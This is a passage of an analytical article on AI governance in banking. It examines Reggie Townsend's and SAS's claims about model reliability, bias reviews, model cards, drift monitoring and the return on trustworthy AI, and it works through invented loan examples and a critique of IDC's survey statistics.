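Predictive models make errors too. A conventional credit model may return the same score every time it receives the same file, which makes it easier to test and explain. But the score is still an estimate of whether someone will repay, and no model can predict with certainty who is about to lose a job. On the podcast, Townsend contrasted generative AI with the balance in a banking app, which has to be exact. A loan decision, unlike a balance, is a forecast, and loan officers were never 100% accurate either. A fair test compares the AI system with the bank's current process and accounts for the consequences of each kind of error.

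Suppose a bad loan costs the bank €5,000 and a wrongly refused customer costs it €400 in lost profit. The results for 10,000 applications might be:

| | Bad loans approved | Good applicants refused | Total errors | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 100 | 500 | 600 | €700,000 |
| Officers using AI | 200 | 300 | 500 | €1,120,000 |

In this invented case, the AI makes fewer mistakes than the officers but loses the bank €420,000 more. It also approves loans for 200 good applicants whom the officers would have refused, and the last column doesn't include that benefit. Neither the accuracy rate nor the cost to the bank is enough on its own to decide whether to use the system.

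In the FT Longitude survey, 82% of bank executives said their organizations already used generative AI for decision-making, which could mean anything from summarizing a file to recommending a refusal. More troubling, 92% reported at least one large language model that their bank had developed or was running outside its formal governance. And 63% said they would accept a model they couldn't explain if it performed better than one they could. These figures don't measure reliability, but they suggest that most bank executives don't share Townsend's caution.

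SAS itself uses generative AI for serious work. It expected to have generated 11 to 15 million lines of code with AI by the end of February 2026, mostly using Anthropic's Claude, according to Techzine. Line counts don't measure quality, but "mission-critical" is too broad a category because errors are easier to catch in some important work, such as programming, than in others. Developers can test code before any customer depends on it, so a fairly high error rate may be tolerable. A wrongful loan refusal usually goes unnoticed because it looks just like a correct one.

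A better rule would be to ask whether a reliable check will catch the error before it causes harm. The bank could let a language model pull income figures from payslips if software compares them with the deposits in the applicant's account. It should be much slower to let the same model write the reasons for a refusal, because a fluent but false reason would mislead the applicant and perhaps the officer. Models also change quickly, so the bank should measure the error rate on its own files and repeat the test whenever the supplier releases a new version.

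### Reviewing bias

Townsend told CIO&Leader that "some bias is okay", giving the example of medical treatments, which should reflect the different biological needs of women and men. He also stressed this positive side of bias on a podcast with Werbach. He thinks that bias exists because people do, and that nobody can eliminate it. In his view, a technologist's job is to flag bias that could do harm, given the model's purpose, so that the organization can decide how to reduce it.

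Lending shows why the distinction is useful. A credit model is meant to give lower scores to people with heavy debts, although this is a bias in the sense that it treats them differently. If it gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes, it may be penalizing them for their ethnicity, even if it has no data on ethnicity. A company can use "some bias is okay" to excuse almost any pattern it finds, so a bank should have to show that a difference helps predict repayment and that no less harmful alternative would predict it nearly as well.

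One practical test is to run the model on past borrowers who repaid in full. Suppose it would have refused 4% of those with steady salaries but 12% of the seasonal workers. The model would then be wrongly refusing seasonal workers three times as often. The bank could retrain it with a full year of income for each applicant, or have officers decide seasonal workers' applications without the model's score.

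In SAS's recommended workflow, teams check that a model's predictions and performance are similar across legally protected groups, according to a 2024 company release. These two aims can conflict. If one group has a lower repayment rate in the bank's data, perhaps because its members earn less, a model generally can't give both groups the same approval rate and the same error rates. The committee should decide which aim takes priority rather than leave the choice to whoever writes the code.

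To compare groups, the bank may need sensitive data such as ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The 2026 amendment gives more companies a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Orrick notes that companies relying on it must show that they strictly need the data, consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, limit access and delete the data promptly.

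Townsend thinks that how often a company should check an AI system depends on its use. He suggested that a bank might review its loan models routinely, a healthcare provider more frequently, and a construction company perhaps not at all. The principle is sound, but sorting by industry contradicts his own advice to govern use cases. A construction company that screens job applicants with AI has as much reason to check as a bank does. The bank could reasonably review its loan model before launch, after any change to the model or the lending policy, and every quarter in between.

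### Model cards

A model card is a short standard document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the idea in the 2018 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish results separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor performance for some groups.

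SAS compares model cards to nutrition labels. When a data scientist registers a model in SAS's software, the software fills in much of the card automatically from information it already holds. The card covers the model's accuracy, fairness and drift, who built it, who is responsible for it and when it was last changed. It also has sections for intended use, out-of-scope uses and limitations. A summary marks the model's health as pass or fail on selected measures. In SAS's *5 reasons AI models need more than good intentions* (2025), one of the company's data scientists demonstrated the process with a simple model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000.

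Automation removes a chore that busy teams skip, and the software can report accuracy more dependably than a person typing it in. It can't know that the bank promised never to use the score for interest rates, or that seasonal workers fare badly, unless someone has tested for that. For the loan model, a useful card might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cut the wait for personal loans under €20,000 from six days to two |
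| Role | Recommends; a loan officer decides |
| Out of scope | Mortgages, business loans, interest rates |
| Owner | Head of lending |
| Data | Five years of the bank's own loans; no purchased shopping data |
| Known weakness | Would have refused 12% of seasonal workers who repaid, against 4% of salaried borrowers |
| Safeguard | Officers decide seasonal workers' applications without the score |
| Alerts | Average score shifts by 5% in a month, or officers overrule more than 15% of recommendations |
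| If it fails | Head of lending switches it off; officers return to the old process |
| Next review | Three months after launch, or at the next change |

The "known weakness" row matters most, and developers tend to leave such entries out. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to complete the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Companies may complete internal cards more fully, particularly where a regulator can ask to see them, but their staff also have more reason to hide a weakness from the executive who wants to launch the model. The committee could refuse to approve a loan model whose card lists no limitations.

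### What the board sees and what operators need

In Townsend's experience, boards discuss the few models with the greatest impact and how much risk the organization can absorb, rather than the detailed history of data. A card gives them an overview. The bank's directors need to know that the loan model exists, whether it is within its limits and who acts if it exceeds them.

The people who run the model need far more, including data lineage, which is the record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. If the model starts refusing nurses, an operator with good lineage records can trace the problem to a hospital payroll file that switched from monthly to weekly pay. Without those records, the team may spend weeks adjusting the model when the fault is in the data. In a report that SAS hosts on its website, the analyst firm Chartis (2026) credits SAS's software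 with tracking lineage from data preparation to deployment.

Operators also need drift alerts. Townsend told BigDATAwire that a company should put all its models in one place and monitor them in the same way, whichever tools its developers used. For the loan model, the bank has to watch both who is applying and how well the score predicts repayment. Changes in the applicants will show up within days, for instance if a local factory closes and many people apply with redundancy pay in their accounts. Changes in the score's accuracy take much longer to appear.

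Only 19% of the banks in the FT Longitude survey monitored drift in real time, and 36% continuously retrained or updated their models. The first figure isn't necessarily a problem, because a monthly check may be enough for loans that take a year to go bad, although a fraud model might need an hourly one. Continuous retraining isn't always desirable, because each new version can introduce errors that the original tests didn't cover.

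A pass mark on a card also depends on who chose the measures and the threshold. Singh asked Townsend how transparent SAS was in auditing its models for bias and flawed decisions, and whether those audits would be public or independently verified. Townsend replied that SAS was in no position to audit large generative models built by other companies, then described the features in Viya that explain a recommendation. He did not say whether anyone outside SAS would check its audits or whether the public would see them. A bank that buys a model from SAS or any other supplier should therefore ask for the test data and methods behind the card. Its internal auditors, or an outside firm with no stake in the sale, can then repeat the most important tests on the bank's own applicants.

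## Making the business case for trustworthy AI

Townsend tells executives that they will recoup what they spend on reviews, tests and model cards. ITPro reported that at SAS's 2025 conference he called governance a "catalyst" for innovation. He also predicted that the organizations that thrive will be those that deploy AI "most responsibly", not simply those that deploy it first.

Townsend argues that customers buy from brands they trust, and that harm from AI can quickly destroy that trust, which is hard to rebuild. He also argues that staff who know the rules can move faster, that good governance helps a company recruit and keep people, and that companies without it risk penalties and lost business. Some of these claims could be true and others false, so a bank deciding how much to spend on governance should consider each one separately.

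### Penalties, contracts and recruitment

The claim about penalties is the easiest to accept, though Townsend said that penalties depend on a company's markets. On the podcast transcribed by StationLM, he added that "trust travels through the supply chain", so a company outside Europe may have to meet European rules to sell there. A supplier trying to sell the bank a credit model could lose the contract because it has no test records. But that happens only if customers ask for the records, and many organizations in Cisco's survey didn't even require contract terms on liability.

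Avoiding a penalty is also different from gaining an advantage. If the law requires every lender to test its credit models, testing gives none of them an edge. Governance software doesn't give a bank an edge either, because SAS will also sell it to the bank's rivals.

Townsend also discussed recruitment and retention on his podcast with Werbach. Trustworthy AI could plausibly help a company recruit and keep AI specialists, who can often choose between employers and may not want to build something harmful. An employee such as a loan officer probably cares more about whether AI will replace them.

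### Whether customers reward good governance

Townsend told Singh that "numerous studies" show people are more likely to buy from brands they trust. He mentioned studies by Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys people about trust, but didn't name a specific one. Few would dispute the general point, but the bank's case depends on a narrower claim, that customers notice how well it governs AI and choose it for that reason. Loan applicants see the interest rate and how long they have to wait, but they don't see the model card. They may say in a survey that they favour ethical brands and still choose a loan with a rate half a point lower.

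SAS's own research gives another reason for doubt. In its 2025 study with IDC, 36% of organizations had high trust in generative AI but weak safeguards, compared with 12% for traditional machine learning, which is easier to explain. SAS bases its claim that such organizations trust generative AI "200% more" on these figures. If experienced managers place more trust in the more humanlike system, customers may well do the same. Until something went wrong, a bank could then win trust with a friendly chatbot and very little governance.

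Townsend is more convincing when he says that harm destroys trust, because customers do notice a scandal. Governance then works like insurance. Suppose the bank has a 2% chance each year of an AI failure that would cost it €20 million in compensation and lost customers. The expected loss is €400,000 a year, so governance that halves the risk is worth €200,000 a year. A programme costing €500,000 a year would need other benefits to pay for itself. The bank can only guess at these numbers, but writing them down would at least show its directors which assumptions they must accept to justify the spending.

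Townsend concedes part of this. He told his podcast interviewer that a company may not be able to draw a "direct line" from a customer's trust to revenue in a given quarter, although he thinks it can still put a value on that trust. The bank could test one link between trust and revenue by showing a random half of online applicants a plain explanation of how it uses AI and how to ask for a human review, then comparing how many in each half finish applying.

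### What IDC measured

SAS's main evidence for a financial return is a study it commissioned from IDC for its *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025). IDC surveyed 2,375 IT professionals and business leaders in North America, Latin America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia Pacific. Most worked for organizations with more than 1,000 employees, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Trust in generative AI surges globally despite gaps in safeguards*. The survey covered many industries but focused on banking, insurance, life sciences and government.

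IDC treated trust as people's willingness to rely on AI. It scored trustworthiness separately, by how far an organization had adopted practices such as data governance, explainability and risk management. SAS calls trustworthiness an "objective measure", but the scores come from a survey rather than tests of AI systems, so a manager who overrates the company's safeguards would raise its score.

IDC then sorted the organizations into four groups:

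| | Low trust in AI | High trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **High trustworthiness score** | 11% (underuse) | 9% (ideal) |
| **Low trustworthiness score** | 45% (laggards) | 35% (overreliance) |

The much-quoted 46% combines the 11% of organizations that underuse good systems with the 35% that rely too much on doubtful ones. In the other 54%, trust and trustworthiness match, but mostly because both are low. For a company worried about its safeguards, a more useful figure is the 80% of organizations that rated low on trustworthiness.

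Townsend and SAS both claim more than the 46% figure supports. According to Robb, Townsend said at a 2026 conference that almost half of AI users like the technology's promise but hesitate to hand over control. That describes the 11% better than the 35%, whose problem is too little hesitation. SAS also concludes that nearly half of these companies' AI potential is "left untapped", but the number of companies with a problem doesn't measure how much each one loses.

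The report also scores 23 countries and groups of countries from 0 to 5 on trustworthiness and on the benefits that organizations report from AI. The correlation between the two scores works out at about 0.5, a moderate link with many exceptions. Canada has one of the highest trustworthiness scores, 3.52, but its benefits score, 3.01, is slightly below average. South Africa scores only 2.72 for trustworthiness but 3.24 for benefits. Countries differ in many other ways, so even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about what a single bank should do.

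### What "60% more likely" means

The best-known result appears in SAS's press release *Study*. IDC divided survey respondents into leaders, who had invested the most in making AI trustworthy, and followers. Leaders were 1.6 times as likely as followers to report "double or greater ROI" (return on investment) on their AI projects. SAS turned this into the headline that organizations building trustworthy AI are 60% more likely to double their return.

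The 60% figure compares leaders' likelihood of doubling their return with followers', though a reader could easily take it to mean that returns rise by 60% or that 60% of leaders doubled theirs. If 20% of followers doubled their return, 32% of leaders did. If only 5% of followers did, 8% of leaders did. The release gives the ratio without the two rates, so an executive can't tell whether governance goes with a big improvement in the odds or a tiny one. It's also unclear whether "double" means getting back €2 for every €1 spent or raising a 10% return to 20%, which are very different results.

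In the second edition of the study, published in September 2026, the figure is much higher. Organizations with trustworthy practices were 15 times more likely to report a strong return, according to *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI* (Gibson, 2026). The new edition probably compares more extreme groups, since the value of governance can't plausibly have grown that much in a year. A large ratio is easy to get when the comparison group almost never succeeds, and fewer than one in 20 "laggards" at least doubled their return, according to Geekzone's *AI market continues to mature in APAC, SAS report shows* (2026), which describes the top performers as "a comparatively small market segment."

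SAS's German office went further in its press release, stating that the likelihood of a profitable project rises 15-fold if a company takes measures to make AI trustworthy (SAS, 2026). A survey that compares different companies can't establish that these measures cause the increase.

### Whether richer companies simply afford more ethics

Singh put the obvious objection to Townsend. Critics argue that better-funded companies can afford both more ethics and better AI projects, so the first need not cause the second. An invented example shows how this could produce SAS's 2025 result even if governance had no effect on returns:

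| | Well-funded companies that doubled their return | Other companies that doubled their return | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 leaders** | 288 of 800 (36%) | 32 of 200 (16%) | 320 (32%) |
| **1,000 followers** | 72 of 200 (36%) | 128 of 800 (16%) | 200 (20%) |

Leaders are 60% more likely than followers to double their return because more of them are well funded. Among well-funded companies, leaders and followers do equally well, and the same is true among companies that aren't well funded.

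The link between AI governance and returns has several possible explanations. Companies whose AI is already profitable may spend some of the proceeds on governance. Enthusiastic managers may rate both their safeguards and their returns generously. IDC also counts data governance towards the trustworthiness score, and clean data improves models whether or not a company has an ethics committee.

Townsend's reply did not address any of this. He first pointed to the study's finding that companies did better when they used AI to improve customer experience, expand market share or strengthen resilience than when they used it to cut costs. IDC's data support this, with a return of $1.83 for each dollar invested in customer experience and $1.54 for cost savings. But the finding concerns what companies use AI for, and a company can try to improve customer experience with or without good governance.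 Singh had asked about causality, but Townsend went on to say that "regardless of causality", better relationships, products and processes improve trust and engagement.

The IAPP survey provides slight independent support for Townsend. Organizations with a governance committee were no less likely to complain of tight budgets than those without one. If it were mainly rich companies that set up committees, one might expect fewer complaints from those that have them. But a rich company can still underfund its governance team, so this is only weak evidence. IDC could provide stronger evidence by comparing companies of similar size, funding and experience with AI, or by following the same companies before and after they invest in governance.

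### Duty and profit

Townsend ended his reply to Singh with the "duty to care", which applies whether or not it raises revenue. This is a respectable ethical answer, but it does not show that governance is profitable. It does make the causation problem less important, since a company's duty to avoid harm would hold even if IDC's ratio turned out to be zero.

The duty conflicts with the sales pitch when preventing harm loses money. Suppose the bank spends €150,000 a year having officers review seasonal workers' applications, and the extra loans bring in €60,000 of profit. An executive who accepted governance because it was a growth driver would have good reason to end the reviews, while one who accepted the duty would keep them or look for a cheaper way to treat those applicants fairly.

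Townsend seems aware of the danger. He said on the July 2026 podcast that advocates "can't just appeal to the pursuit of profit" and have to speak to people in terms that matter to them. Yet when his interviewer asked which companies would win the next two years, he answered those that "accept their duty", which makes duty sound like a winning strategy again. The Bridgecast summarizes his thesis more modestly, saying that doing well and doing good "are not mutually exclusive". That claim is easier to defend because it requires only that the two sometimes go together.

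A bank can use both arguments if it applies them in the right order. The committee should first set limits on harm that hold regardless of profit, then use expected returns to choose among the projects that stay within them. If it starts with returns, it will have to justify each limit again every time budgets are tight.

### Whether governance makes companies faster

Townsend defended slowing down when he told SiliconANGLE (2023), "We have speed limits for a reason," and argued that "taking a beat from time to time is a good idea". He now resists the idea that governance slows companies at all. In the short run it does, because reviews take time and refusals stop projects, and a committee must sometimes cause such delays to be useful.

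The speed claim makes more sense for the company as a whole. An employee who knows that the bank allows ChatGPT for drafting account plans can start without waiting for a manager's opinion. Townsend also argues that governance becomes a "roadblock" when it comes after a team has finished building something, so earlier reviews should reduce rework. The bank benefits overall only if these savings, together with avoided failures and the reuse of tools across departments, outweigh the delay.

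Suppose the bank starts 20 AI projects a year and each review takes three weeks, delaying them by 60 weeks in total. If the reviews prevent one failed launch that would have taken 40 weeks to repair, and a shared payslip reader saves another 25 weeks, the bank gains five weeks. One slow review could turn that gain into a loss. But if the committee clears 15 low-risk projects in a day each and spends four weeks on each of the other five, the total delay falls to about 23 weeks. With the same savings, the bank gains 42 weeks instead of five, so the design of the reviews matters more here than whether the bank has them.

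Review times varied just as widely among the organizations that Hadley and colleagues studied, from almost no time to more than a year. Some interviewees said their coworkers saw governance as a loss. Those coworkers may have been biased, since they could see every delay but none of the failures that a review prevented. Governance teams have the opposite bias, because they can claim to have prevented disasters that would never have happened.

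The speed claim also depends on Townsend's condition that governance be part of the workflow. Otherwise, he wrote for SAS, "people will go around it". He told a podcast interviewer that employees already have more than enough to do, and that a compliance officer who adds another task will probably lose the argument. He would rather spread the work across the organization and build it into processes from the design stage.

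He admits that long-established companies often can't do that, because they have to fit governance into existing processes. The bank is one of them. Its loan system may have no place to record a model's purpose or an officer's reason for overruling a score, and adding one could take months. Until then, officers would have to fill in a separate form, which is the sort of extra step they will avoid.

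The bank should therefore be wary if approvals suddenly get faster. If fewer tools are also being submitted for review, the committee's queue may be shorter only because employees have stopped asking for approval.
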